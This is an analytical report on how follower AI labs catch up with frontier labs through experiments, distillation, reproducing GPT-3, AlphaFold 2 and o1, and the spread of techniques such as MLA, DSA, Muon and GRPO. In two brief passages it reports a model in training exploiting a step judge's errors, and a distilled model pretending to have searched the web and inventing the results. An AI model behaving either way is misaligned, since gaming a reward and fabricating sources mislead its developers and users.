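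A follower that skipped about 44% of the experiments would spend 65% as much as the leader, which matches Mansfield's average. Even if it skipped all of them, it would still spend a fifth as much as the leader. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute therefore could not make up the difference by skipping experiments alone, unless frontier labs spend at least 90% of their compute on experiments. Otherwise, it would also need a final run that uses less compute, or it would have to accept a weaker or later model.

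Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend so much on experiments that they are far from the bottom row of the table. In the table, a follower that skipped more than three-quarters of the leader's experiments would spend less on experiments than on its final run. These companies may still skip more than that, because they may avoid almost all of the leader's failed experiments and spend the savings on testing their own ideas. Their accounts don't show how much they would have had to experiment if nobody had gone before them. And if Cohen and Levinthal are right, a follower needs to run some experiments just to be able to use what others have found.

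Frontier labs also borrow ideas, and some innovations help larger labs more than smaller ones. Epoch AI gives the example of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with training compute.

A shortage of compute can also push a lab to be inventive. A small lab has a strong reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of compute, whereas a frontier lab loses far more if such an idea fails in a huge training run. But Epoch AI doubts that labs with little compute innovate faster overall, because Google and OpenAI developed many of the most important advances, including the first reasoning models.

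In one study that Epoch AI cites, a firm's market value rose by 2 to 3% when other firms working on similar technology increased their research spending by 10%. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that firms gain too little from each other's research to offset a tenfold shortage of compute, though it acknowledges that the measures are not directly comparable. The estimate is weak evidence here because it describes ordinary firms rather than followers that set out to imitate a leader, and because a firm's market value can also fall when its rivals' research makes them stronger competitors.

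### If the frontier stood still for a year

If frontier labs paused for long enough, followers that copy would fall behind followers that do their own research, even if their lags had been identical until then. Suppose all frontier labs pause for 12 months when two followers are each four months behind. The first follower only trains on the outputs of frontier models. It improves for four months, until it matches the last models released before the pause, and then has nothing left to copy. The second does its own research at the pace the frontier used to move. It also catches up in month 4, but it keeps improving, and by month 12 it is eight months of progress past the old frontier.

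Most real followers would fall in between. Let *p* be the speed of a lab's own research as a fraction of the frontier's former speed. If the lab kept a steady distance before the freeze, copying must have supplied the rest of its progress. It would therefore still catch up in month 4, then advance at speed *p* and be 8 × *p* months ahead by month 12. If it lost access to frontier models on the first day of the freeze, it would have only its own research from the start and would end up 12 × *p* − 4 months ahead, or behind if that number is negative.

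| Speed of own research (p) | After 12 months, with access to frontier models | After 12 months, without access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (copier) | Level | 4 months behind |
| 0.25 | 2 months ahead | 1 month behind |
| 0.5 | 4 months ahead | 2 months ahead |
| 1 (independent) | 8 months ahead | 8 months ahead |

Every follower in the table catches up at the same moment if it has access. A pause of less than four months would therefore reveal little about how much a lab depends on copying, unless the lab also lost access.

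AI Under Heaven suggests that a slowdown in the United States "may be no bad thing", since American labs are likely to stay ahead as long as Chinese labs feel pressure to copy them. In this model, American labs would stay ahead through a long pause only if Chinese labs made almost no progress except by copying. A lab whose own research moves at a quarter of the frontier's speed would take the lead well before the end of the year.

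The model's numbers depend on three simplifying assumptions. The first is that the followers' compute keeps growing as before, though a lab short of chips might slow down. The second is that the frontier labs have no stronger models in reserve. If they do, a follower would overtake only the publicly available models. The third is that a copier matches its teacher exactly. A real copier might fall short or, by combining outputs from several models with some training of its own, go slightly beyond.

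The least realistic assumption is probably that a lab does research as fast when it leads as when it follows. Until month 4, the independent lab is working towards results it knows are possible. After that, it loses time to its own dead ends. If following takes 70% as long as leading, as it did on average for the products Mansfield studied, the lab would move at 70% of its earlier speed once it took the lead. It would then finish the year 5.6 months ahead instead of 8.

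A real copier would also start doing research once it ran out of things to copy. How quickly it could start would depend on its staff's earlier work. A lab that had never run its own experiments would be close to lockout, while MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which spend most of their training budgets on experiments, would have much less to learn.

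## Case histories: how long it took others to reproduce a breakthrough

Three breakthroughs show how quickly other teams can follow a leader that withholds its model, its method or both: OpenAI's language model GPT-3 (2020), DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold 2 (2020) and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 (2024). Rivals matched or nearly matched them in anywhere from a few months to two years. As far as outsiders can tell, the best reproductions did not rely on distilling the original.

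### GPT-3

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper describing GPT-3's design and size, so rivals did not have to discover a new algorithm. Four months earlier, OpenAI researchers had published scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a language model improves with more compute, data and parameters. The company did not release GPT-3's weights or the software that spread its training across many chips.

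Ben Cottier traced what other developers did after GPT-3 in case studies from 2022. He examined nine projects in detail, two of which produced models weaker than GPT-3. In all, he counted ten comparable models from other developers by May 2022. Only Meta's OPT-175B was an explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3. The other developers changed something, such as the model's size or main language, partly because a new result attracts more attention than a copy.

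DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was the quickest. It finished a better model, Gopher, in December 2020 but did not publish it for another year. The length of the delay depends on which dates one compares:

| Counting from | Counting to | Months |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's paper (May 2020) | End of Gopher's training (December 2020) | 7 |
| End of GPT-3's training (about October 2019) | End of Gopher's training (December 2020) | 14 |
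| GPT-3's paper (May 2020) | Gopher's paper (December 2021) | 19 |

The date for the end of GPT-3's training is Cottier's low-confidence guess. None of the three intervals measures how long DeepMind took to reproduce GPT-3, because DeepMind had already begun scaling up its language models when the GPT-3 paper came out. The first comparable model to be announced publicly was HyperCLOVA, from the South Korean company Naver, in May 2021.

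Meta published OPT-175B in May 2022, about two years after the GPT-3 paper. The project took only 78 days from its start to a trained model, including 33 days for the training run, and Meta published four months later. Meta therefore began the project about 17 months after the GPT-3 paper came out.

Cottier at first counted OPT-175B as a successful replication of GPT-3 because it was about 2% less accurate on average across 14 tests. But practitioners found it much worse in actual use, and he later wrote that he probably should not have counted it. Replicating GPT-3 may therefore have taken more than two years.

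Meta's final training run cost about $1.7 million by Cottier's estimate, against $12 million for GPT-3. Most of the saving came from better chips. Meta used Nvidia's A100, which was up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's V100s and cost about the same to rent. A lab that had never heard of GPT-3 would also have saved that money by waiting. Cottier estimates total spending, including experiments, at $49 million for OpenAI and $6 million for Meta. These totals can't show whether Meta skipped OpenAI's failed experiments, because he derived both by multiplying the cost of the final run by an assumed factor.

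Cottier concludes that compute held other developers back the most. Those who succeeded had roughly $1 million to $10 million to spend on compute, which on average cost them about 16 times as much as salaries. EleutherAI, a research collective that wanted to replicate GPT-3, depended on free chips from a cloud company. It could use only about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute, and its model, GPT-NeoX-20B, performed significantly worse than GPT-3.

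Engineering skill came second. A model of this size doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers have to split it across hundreds or thousands and keep them all busy. Such engineers weren't necessarily easy to find, even though labs spent little on their salaries. With one possible exception, only labs with teams of ten or more produced a comparable model. A leading contributor to GPT-NeoX estimated a 40 to 50% chance that his team had the necessary skill. Cottier thinks this is too high, because the team never had enough chips to run into the problems that appear at full scale.

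Open software made up for part of the shortage of skill. In September 2019, Nvidia released Megatron-LM, a set of programs for splitting a large model across many chips. Meta, EleutherAI, the Israeli company AI21 Labs and BigScience, an open research collaboration, all built on it. Because OpenAI had kept its training software secret, Narayanan and colleagues had to work out how to train efficiently on thousands of chips, and they published their methods in 2021. The software saved later teams much of the engineering work, but they still had to pay for compute.

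### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape a protein folds into from its sequence of amino acids. In late 2020 it won CASP14, a contest in predicting protein structures, with David Baker's group at the University of Washington in second place. AlphaFold 2's summed score was 244.0 and the runner-up's was 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*.

DeepMind first published its full method on 15 July 2021, in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). On the same day, Baker's group published its own model, RoseTTAFold, in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021). For about seven months, therefore, the group knew that AlphaFold 2 worked but had only an outline of how.

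According to Epoch AI's reconstruction, scientists knew from that outline that AlphaFold 2 compared the protein's sequence with those of related proteins, used attention (the mechanism that determines which parts of its input a Transformer combines) and produced the 3D structure directly. They also knew that its final stage handled a rotated protein in the same way as an unrotated one. Baek and colleagues had to find their own architecture, method of scoring errors during training, and training techniques.

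RoseTTAFold came fairly close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. The TM-score measures how well a predicted protein shape matches the real one, and 100% is a perfect match. On the CASP14 proteins, RoseTTAFold averaged about 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 about 90.2%, according to figures Epoch AI read off a chart, so RoseTTAFold was about twice as far from a perfect score.

It is less clear whether RoseTTAFold took more or less compute than AlphaFold 2. Baek and colleagues trained it for four weeks on 64 V100 chips. Epoch AI converts this into 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, about half its estimate of 3 × 10²¹ for AlphaFold 2. The conversion implies a maximum of about 30 trillion operations a second per chip, which is roughly a V100's speed without its special units for multiplying matrices. With those units, the maximum is 125 trillion. If the group used them and reached the same share of maximum speed that Epoch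 assumes, the total would be about 5.8 × 10²¹, nearly twice the estimate for AlphaFold 2.

This is a clear example of a lab catching up quickly without distillation, because DeepMind had not yet released AlphaFold 2 for others to run. But Baker's group was not a typical follower, since it had come second in the contest. AlphaFold 2 also took only about a hundredth of GPT-3's training compute, so an academic group could compete.

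### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. Before answering, o1 generates a long chain of reasoning in which it tries ideas, finds mistakes and starts again. OpenAI showed users only a summary of this chain. Rivals had to work from o1's test results, OpenAI's statement that it had used reinforcement learning, and eight complete chains published as examples.

Rivals announced their first reasoning models within ten weeks of o1's release. *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) lists five attempts by other teams as of 22 November, including DeepSeek's R1-Lite and Moonshot AI's k0-math. It scores each attempt out of 100 for how much its developers had disclosed, and none got more than 33. Google released a reasoning model in December, DeepSeek released the full R1 in January 2025, and Anthropic followed in February.

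R1 is the most useful of these cases for judging how much a follower must copy, because DeepSeek later explained in detail how it trained the model.

### DeepSeek's route: rewarding correct answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. One of them, R1-Zero, was an experiment in using RL alone. The team started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pre-trained, and gave it no examples of good reasoning to imitate. They set it problems in mathematics, coding and logic that a program could check. An attempt earned a reward if its final answer was correct and if it kept the reasoning separate from the answer. The team placed no other conditions on how the model reasoned.

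For each question, R1-Zero produced 16 attempts. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt's reward r with those of the others:

advantage = (r − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four of the 16 attempts are correct and, for simplicity, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, within limits that keep the model from changing too much at once. If all 16 attempts are correct or all are wrong, no attempt is better than the others and the model learns nothing from that question. A model therefore has to solve hard problems at least occasionally before this method can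 improve it.

The model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per training step, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. Its average score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had shown it how.

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a solution. To build R1, the team first trained the base model to imitate a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then applied RL with an extra reward for keeping to one language. Next, it collected good outputs, added material on writing and other general tasks, and trained the model to imitate the mixture. A final round of RL also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

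These stages raised R1's score on AIME, a mathematics test, to 79.8%, only about two points above R1-Zero's, and the first imitation stage temporarily cut it to 59%. They did more to improve instruction-following and general usefulness. On ArenaHard, which tests how well a model answers users' requests, R1-Zero scored 53.6 and R1 scored 92.3. DeepSeek could also use R1's reasoning to train much smaller models.

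R1-Zero was not trained to imitate worked solutions after pre-training, so it cannot have acquired its reasoning by direct distillation from o1. Its base model, V3-Base, may still have picked up knowledge indirectly from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues write that they pre-trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. They deny deliberately adding OpenAI's outputs in the last phase of pre-training, when developers often use their best data.

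Those web pages could matter for RL as well as for general knowledge. The team believes that V3-Base was trained on a lot of worked reasoning in mathematics and code, which helped it produce plausible attempts for RL to select from. Nobody has measured how much of this reasoning came from OpenAI's models. Anyone who pre-trained on the public web after ChatGPT appeared, including other frontier labs, would have had some text from those models in their data.

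All of this is DeepSeek's own account. Its statement about OpenAI's outputs concerns pre-training, but R1, unlike R1-Zero, was also trained by imitation in later stages.

### Shanghai's two routes

A team led by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University tried to work out o1's method and to distil the model, and published the results of both attempts.

Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) reported on the first attempt in Part 1 of *O1 Replication Journey*, less than four weeks after OpenAI announced o1. They did not expect to match the model and wanted mainly to record their attempts, including failures, so that others could avoid the same mistakes. They began with eight examples published by OpenAI, in which words such as "wait" and "alternatively" suggested that o1 doubled back when an approach failed. They concluded that a model should learn from the whole search for a solution, including wrong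 turns and corrections, and called this "journey learning".

Training data of this kind was scarce, so the researchers tried four ways of making it. In their main approach, they built a tree of possible solution steps, used another model to judge each step, and traced a route that included some errors before it reached the right answer. They also let a model choose when to backtrack, had one model criticise another's reasoning, and recorded how people solve problems.

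With only 327 training examples, journey learning beat ordinary training on correct solutions by about eight percentage points on a standard set of mathematics problems. The gain held for two versions of a small DeepSeek model, but the result only compares two training methods and does not show that either brought the model near o1. The method also relied partly on OpenAI's models. According to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), the team used GPT-4 to refine some of the steps and found that labels from o1-mini, the smaller version of o1, produced a better judge of steps than an existing automatic method did.

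In Part 2, six weeks later, Huang and colleagues took what they call the shortcut. They could not copy o1-mini's hidden reasoning, so they prompted it to expand its summaries into full solutions. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to imitate tens of thousands of these solutions, without search or RL.

| Model | How its developer trained it | Score on AIME 2024 |
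|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI's own method | 40% (12 of 30) |
| o1-mini | OpenAI's own method | 70% (21 of 30) |
| Shanghai's model | Distillation from o1-mini | 43% (13 of 30) |
| R1-Zero | RL only | 77.9% |
| R1 | RL and imitation | 79.8% |

The "surpassing" in Part 2's subtitle refers to a margin of one problem over o1-preview, and the student solved eight fewer problems than its teacher. The results omit the Alibaba model's score before distillation, so they don't show how much the o1-mini data added. The R1 figures come from DeepSeek's own tests of a much larger model, so the table doesn't establish which method is better. It does show that a follower using RL could pass a score that this distilled model fell well short of.

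In a further trial, the team trained a general Alibaba model on 10,750 English and Chinese examples made from about 5,000 o1 outputs. All the examples were about mathematics, but experts rated the model's answers to general questions higher after the training, with scores rising from 81.6 to 88.0 on one set and from 77.2 to 87.2 on another. The model also became better at rejecting false assumptions in a question. However, its score on one of three safety tests fell from 92.0 to 86.5, and it got more factual questions wrong, partly because it wrote as if it had used a search engine, which it had no means of doing, and made up the results.

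### What the Shanghai team thought the shortcut would cost

Huang and colleagues published their success largely as a warning. They argue that a distilled model can never surpass its teacher, and that a lab which relies on distillation fails to develop the methods and computing infrastructure behind the original breakthrough. With less capacity for its own research, the lab then depends even more on distillation. They especially worry that students may learn to write good prompts and tune models without learning why anything works. They recommend continuing to use distillation while also investing in fundamental research.

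This resembles the lockout that Cohen and Levinthal describe, but the Shanghai team reports no measurements of its effect on labs or students. The claim about a ceiling fits the team's own result but is too strong as a general rule. R1 came out only two months later, so the available shortcut had not stopped DeepSeek from doing the harder work.

DeepSeek's success also casts doubt on the Shanghai team's idea of what the harder work involved. Qin and colleagues had inferred from o1's examples that they needed to use tree search and judge individual steps. Guo and colleagues trained R1-Zero without doing either, rewarding only the result and the format. They avoided using a model to judge the steps because a model in training can learn to exploit such a judge's mistakes. OpenAI has not disclosed enough to show which approach is closer to its own. Either way, followers learned from o1's abilities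 which problem to work on, but they could still settle on a plausible method that was more complicated than necessary.

### How much it helps to know that something is possible

Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up work on large language models at Google and DeepMind by six months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1 to 18 months. DeepMind finished Gopher seven months after GPT-3's paper. If the full six-month speedup applied to Gopher, it would otherwise have taken 13 months. Cottier based his estimate partly on past trends in training compute, from which he infers that GPT-3 arrived 11 months early. One researcher at another lab thought GPT-3 had moved others forward by about a year, but a former Google engineer found it impressive but not surprising.

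Even a precise estimate would not isolate the effect of knowing that GPT-3 was possible, because rivals also had a paper that explained how to build it. The paper attracted little attention at first. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 to 2% of their later peak for about six weeks, then rose steeply in mid-July, when people with early access began to post demonstrations such as working computer code. This suggests that seeing a model work can persuade people who would not have acted on a technical paper, but it does not show that the demonstrations changed any lab's plans.

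The three cases do not suggest that more disclosure leads to faster reproduction. OpenAI revealed the most about GPT-3 and the least about o1, yet rivals reproduced o1 sooner. A likely reason is that by late 2024 several labs already had strong base models and the software to train them further, so they could test a guess about o1 without first pre-training a new model. In 2020 few organisations could have trained a model of GPT-3's size, however well they understood the paper.

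Epoch AI reports a second-hand rumour that Anthropic reproduced o1's kind of reasoning about two weeks after the announcement. Preparation would also explain that speed. If the rumour is true, Anthropic took more than four months after that to release a reasoning model to the public, and release dates would be a poor measure of how fast a well-equipped lab can reproduce an idea.

### Failed attempts and unknown starting dates

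Teams that fail rarely publish, so histories like these consist mostly of successes. Cottier could include EleutherAI's attempt because the group worked in public. He could not rule out secret projects, and a company that gave up on copying GPT-3 would have had little reason to announce it. Breakthroughs that nobody reproduced are also less likely to become case histories.

The time until the first success also depends on how many teams try. If each team has a 10% chance of succeeding in any given month, a single team will need ten months on average, but the first of ten independent teams will succeed after about a month and a half on average. Many more organisations could attempt a reasoning model in 2024 than a 175-billion-parameter model in 2020, so part of the difference in speed may come from the number of attempts, and the fastest team's time would be a poor guide to how long a typical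 follower needs.

Epoch AI points out that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so rivals were further behind than the public dates imply. How long OpenAI took to develop o1 is also unknown, so a comparison like Mansfield's between the time needed to innovate and the time needed to imitate isn't possible.

The gap between two labs' releases can understate how long the follower worked, because the follower may have started before the leader's announcement. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI announced o1, but it had published GRPO, the method it used to train R1, in February 2024, seven months before the announcement. DeepSeek was therefore already using RL to improve mathematical reasoning when it learned of o1. Counted from the GRPO publication, the work that led to R1 took at least 11 months.

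## How techniques spread through papers, open models and people

Follower labs openly borrow from each other, and a new technique can appear in a rival's model within a few months. This borrowing is easy to trace because DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI credit one another by name in their technical reports. It is much harder to trace what followers learn from frontier labs, which rarely explain how they train their models.

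### What four of the techniques do

DeepSeek's Multi-head Latent Attention (MLA) saves memory by compressing the records a language model keeps of every earlier token, as *LongStraw* (2026) describes. The model refers back to these records as it writes, and in a long text they fill much of the chip's memory. In tests that Zhipu AI reports in *GLM-5* (2026), the compressed record held 576 numbers per token in each layer, compared with 2,048 in a more common design.

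With DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), a model quickly scores each earlier token and uses only those with the highest scores, at most 2,048 in Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2. Zhipu AI says this cuts the computation for attention in long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

Muon is an optimiser, the rule that turns a model's errors on each batch of text into changes to its weights. It treats a whole table of weights at once and evens out the change so that a few strong patterns in the errors do not dominate. Jordan and colleagues published it in 2024, and it worked well on small models. Liu, Su and colleagues showed in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) that it also works on larger ones, using it to train a model called Moonlight for Moonshot AI.

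GRPO, the RL method behind DeepSeek's R1, needs less memory than Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method from which DeepSeek derived it.

### How long other labs took to adopt them

| Technique | First report | Later use | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | DeepSeekMath, February 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 (same lab) | 11 |
| MLA | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 14 |
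| MLA | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | GLM-5, February 2026 | 21 |
| Overall design of DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | Moonlight, February 2025 | 2 |
| Muon for larger models | Moonlight, February 2025 | DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | 14 |
| DSA | DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | GLM-5, February 2026 | 2 |
| DSA | DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 11 |

The dates are those of the technical reports, except for DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, where they are release dates. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) gives the months of DeepSeek's reports from V2 onwards in its reference list.

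Some of the intervals are inexact. Moonshot AI probably adopted MLA after nine months rather than 14, because its Kimi website describes Moonlight's design as similar to that of DeepSeek-V3, which uses MLA. Zhipu AI had more than two months to study DSA, because DeepSeek had already tried it in an experimental model, V3.2-Exp.

How long a lab takes to adopt a technique probably depends more on when it trains its next model than on how hard the technique is to learn. A lab can add DSA to a finished model with some extra training, but it normally chooses an optimiser before pre-training starts. Moonshot AI published its results on Muon two months after DeepSeek's V3 report, too late for V3. DeepSeek switched to Muon in V4, its next major design, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) credits both Jordan's team and Moonshot AI's.

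A lab's researchers can also start work on a technique before the lab publishes a paper on it. Jianlin Su, one of Moonlight's authors, wrote a blog post about Muon in 2024, the year Muon appeared. *Muon* (2025) cites that post.

GRPO spread across the field. Wolfe's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* says that most early RL work on language models used PPO, but recent research on reasoning relies on GRPO. Researchers outside the three companies have also taken up the other techniques. By February 2025, *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) had presented a way to adapt existing models to use MLA. Two months after Moonlight, *Dion* (2025) examined Muon's overhead in a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's.

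### Borrowed techniques need more work

A published technique often causes new problems in another lab's model. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that when Moonshot AI used Muon to train a trial model with 53 billion parameters, the scores that determine how much attention each token gets soon rose above 1,000. Scores that high usually make training unstable. One standard remedy needs the full records that MLA compresses, so it does not work with MLA. The team invented its own remedy, QK-Clip, which shrinks the relevant weights whenever a score passes 100, and then trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in errors.

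Zhipu AI had a different problem with the same combination. When it trained with Muon, a model with MLA scored 33.5 on HumanEval, a programming test, while one with the more common attention design scored 38.5. The company changed Muon to treat each attention "head" separately, which raised the score to 36.7. Zhipu AI says the modified version matches the common design, but the change recovered only about two-thirds of the loss on HumanEval and on BBH, a reasoning test.

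Some of DeepSeek's choices also suited only DeepSeek. Zhipu AI found that DeepSeek had picked its number of attention heads to fit one Nvidia chip, the H800, so Zhipu used a third fewer for other hardware. Moonshot AI used half as many as DeepSeek. Its experiments showed that doubling its number of heads would reduce errors by only about 1% but require 83% more computation to run the model on long texts.

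DSA gives the clearest figure for how much training a follower might save. DeepSeek used 943.7 billion tokens to adapt its model to DSA, while Zhipu AI used 20 billion, about 2% as many. Some of the difference may not be due to following, because DeepSeek may have trained for longer than necessary.

Zhipu AI also used a lot of compute to check that DSA was the right choice. It tested four alternatives on an older model with 9 billion parameters, training each on 190 billion tokens, and tested DSA itself on another small model, using 150 billion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens times the number of parameters the model uses for each token. By that rule, which ignores the extra compute needed for long texts, each of the four alternatives took about twice as much compute as adapting GLM-5. This may help explain why Zhipu AI spends more on experiments than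 on final training runs, even though it borrows so much.

### Reusing a design and reusing a trained model

Other labs can reuse both the weights and the architecture of an open model. The architecture is the network's design, such as how many layers it has and how they connect. A lab that reuses only the architecture skips some design experiments, but it still has to collect data and pay for pre-training, which a lab that starts from the weights can avoid.

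People confused copying a model's design with reusing its trained weights in the case of 01.AI, a Chinese start-up that the investor Lee Kai-Fu founded in 2023. Eight months later, its model topped a leader board for open systems. In February 2024, The Straits Times carried a New York Times report that some of the model's technology came from Meta's LLaMA. Lee replied that building on open technology was standard practice and that 01.AI had trained the model from scratch with its own data and algorithms. If so, the company had copied Meta's design but not its weights. Fine-tuning does reuse the weights, and in the same report Jenny Xiao, an investor, said many Chinese companies fine-tuned Western models because the ones they built from scratch were "not very good".

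By 2025, leading Chinese labs were borrowing designs from each other. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 both have 61 layers and are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks ("experts") and use only a few for each token. Both select eight experts per token, from 384 in Kimi K2 and 256 in DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot increased the number after finding in its own experiments that more experts improve a model for the same training compute.

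Labs have continued to combine one another's techniques. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro replaces the previous version's MLA layers with DSA. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3-Flash combines both DeepSeek techniques with a form of attention from Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 also has essentially the same compressed experts as Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model from the American chip company Nvidia.

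Chinese labs still train their own models rather than sharing one. Shao, in *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, suggests that DeepSeek is becoming a common base for the others. Her guest, Nathan Lambert, helps lead post-training at the Allen Institute for AI and visited many of the labs in spring 2026. He replied that if the labs had a common base, the others would do only post-training, but they spend heavily on pre-training their own models. He thought any American adviser would have called one lab's pre-training run too risky because it had lasted so long. He said the labs test DeepSeek's ideas but drop those that don't improve their own models.

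Newcomers have benefited most visibly from this open work. Willison (2025) quotes Lambert's estimate that many Chinese companies took only six months to come close to the best open models, and that some had started after DeepSeek's success. But they could also have trained on the outputs of open or closed models, so their speed does not show how much the open designs alone contributed.

### From open research to frontier labs

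Epoch AI points out that frontier labs also follow the academic literature. But outsiders can rarely tell when a closed lab has adopted a technique, because the lab does not publish its architecture or optimiser and its products reveal little about either. MLA would make a model cheaper to run, for example, but so would better chips. Muon is used only in training, so customers would have no obvious way to detect it.

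Nvidia's models are easier to study because the company releases them. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW, the usual optimiser, on Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-V3 and a larger model. It finds that Muon does at least as well on both. This shows that Muon works beyond the Chinese models, but it doesn't show that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use it.

Even if a frontier lab confirmed that it used a published method, it might have discovered the method before publication. Buck and Anders say in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. These laws describe how to divide training compute between a larger model and more data.

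Followers have commercial reasons to publish even though the leaders can read what they write. China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* quotes a Moonshot AI researcher as saying that without open source "no-one knows who we are". Lambert told Shao that open releases are the only way for Chinese labs to influence the American market, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn more by keeping their models closed. Followers therefore share many of their methods with the frontier labs and get few in return. Publishing probably does more to keep followers level with each other than to bring them closer to the frontier.

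### Whether secrecy has slowed the spread

OpenAI has become more secretive about its most important methods, revealing less about o1's than it did about GPT-3's. Buck and Anders say the company kept o1's capabilities secret for about ten months before release. They also say that little is public about how frontier companies train a model's character, although a commenter on their post considers the subject fairly open.

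Buck and Anders expect the leading company to reveal less over time. Companies increasingly sell finished products, such as coding agents, which make it harder for outsiders to see what the underlying model is doing. A company whose AI systems sped up its own research might also feel less pressure to release its best models. These are forecasts, and they note that at the time of writing, competition was making companies release models faster.

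Companies have changed their minds about open weights in both directions. According to Epoch AI, Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in July 2024, but by April 2026 Meta reportedly planned to release its next models closed, with open versions only "eventually". Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek released R1. Lambert's *Open models recap* reports that Alibaba kept its best models closed from mid-2024 but had announced by July 2026 that its next large model would be open.

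Techniques do not seem to be spreading more slowly among followers. Zhipu AI adopted DSA much faster than it had adopted MLA, although the timing of its models may explain the difference. These adoption times cover only labs that publish, so they cannot show whether knowledge now leaves frontier labs more slowly.

A follower can also make a frontier lab's secrecy less effective by developing its own method and publishing it, as DeepSeek did with R1.

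### What insiders know

Buck, a safety researcher who works outside the frontier companies, tried to estimate how much their employees know that he doesn't. He guessed that access to one company's private information would be as useful to him as learning immediately everything he would otherwise learn over the next 2.5 months or so. The company employees he asked gave similar answers.

This is less than half the roughly six months by which the best open-weight models trailed in early 2026, but the two figures measure different things. Buck was judging how useful the information would be for making AI safe, and he considered algorithms and architecture the least important part of it. A competitor trying to build a better model would care about them much more.

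He doubts that the companies have many valuable secrets, partly because open-weight models are close behind despite having less compute and worse data. But he adds in a footnote that these models probably relied heavily on distillation, so their makers' algorithms may be further behind than the models' scores suggest.

One commenter on the post has the opposite impression, that the labs have kept many secrets from outside researchers. The commenter can't reconcile this with the short lag and offers three possible explanations: distillation helps followers more than Buck implies, open models are worse than they seem, or the secrets don't matter much. If the secrets matter and the open models' scores are accurate, followers must be making up for the missing knowledge some other way, and distillation is an obvious candidate.

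The same commenter believes that much more information passes between frontier labs than from them to open developers. Buck says he often hears good gossip about one company from friends at another. Both are personal impressions. Buck has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew how to train a model like o1, and Anthropic is rumoured to have reproduced o1's kind of reasoning within about two weeks. Both stories are hearsay, but if they are true, rivals went months without learning the method and then needed very little time once they had seen the result.

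### Researchers who move

Researchers in China change employers about as readily as those in the United States, according to Lambert's account of his visits, *Notes from inside China's AI labs* (Interconnects). Many Beijing labs are a short walk or taxi ride apart, so researchers can change jobs without moving house.

Much of the staff is also temporary. Kevin Xu, who was on the same trip, writes in Interconnected (2026) that many of the main contributors are doctoral students on internships of one or two years. They have the same access to data, computing power and systems as full-time employees, so they can take detailed knowledge of one lab's methods to the next. Lambert says that OpenAI and Anthropic offer no internships.

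Xu adds that most of these interns attended Chinese universities and have never studied abroad. They follow the field closely on X and discuss technical subjects in English, but few are likely to have worked at an American frontier lab. Epoch AI notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. People therefore probably carry more know-how between Chinese labs than from American labs to Chinese ones.

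### What visitors saw in Chinese labs

Lambert calls the Chinese labs "perfect fast-followers". Building a good language model requires hundreds of small improvements that work well together. He thinks Chinese researchers are more willing to do unglamorous work and to let the team drop their ideas. Students also come without fixed beliefs about what should work. He considers these traits especially useful once another lab has shown that something is possible.

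The same habits may be a disadvantage in original research. Academic leaders told Lambert that they wanted to encourage more ambitious work, but some technical leaders doubted this would happen soon because it would require changes to education and incentives. If the technical leaders are right, the labs' culture could keep the labs behind even if they stopped copying. In an online reply to Lambert, a Moonshot AI engineer gave a more practical reason for the labs' low costs, saying that it helps to be catching up rather than pushing the frontier.

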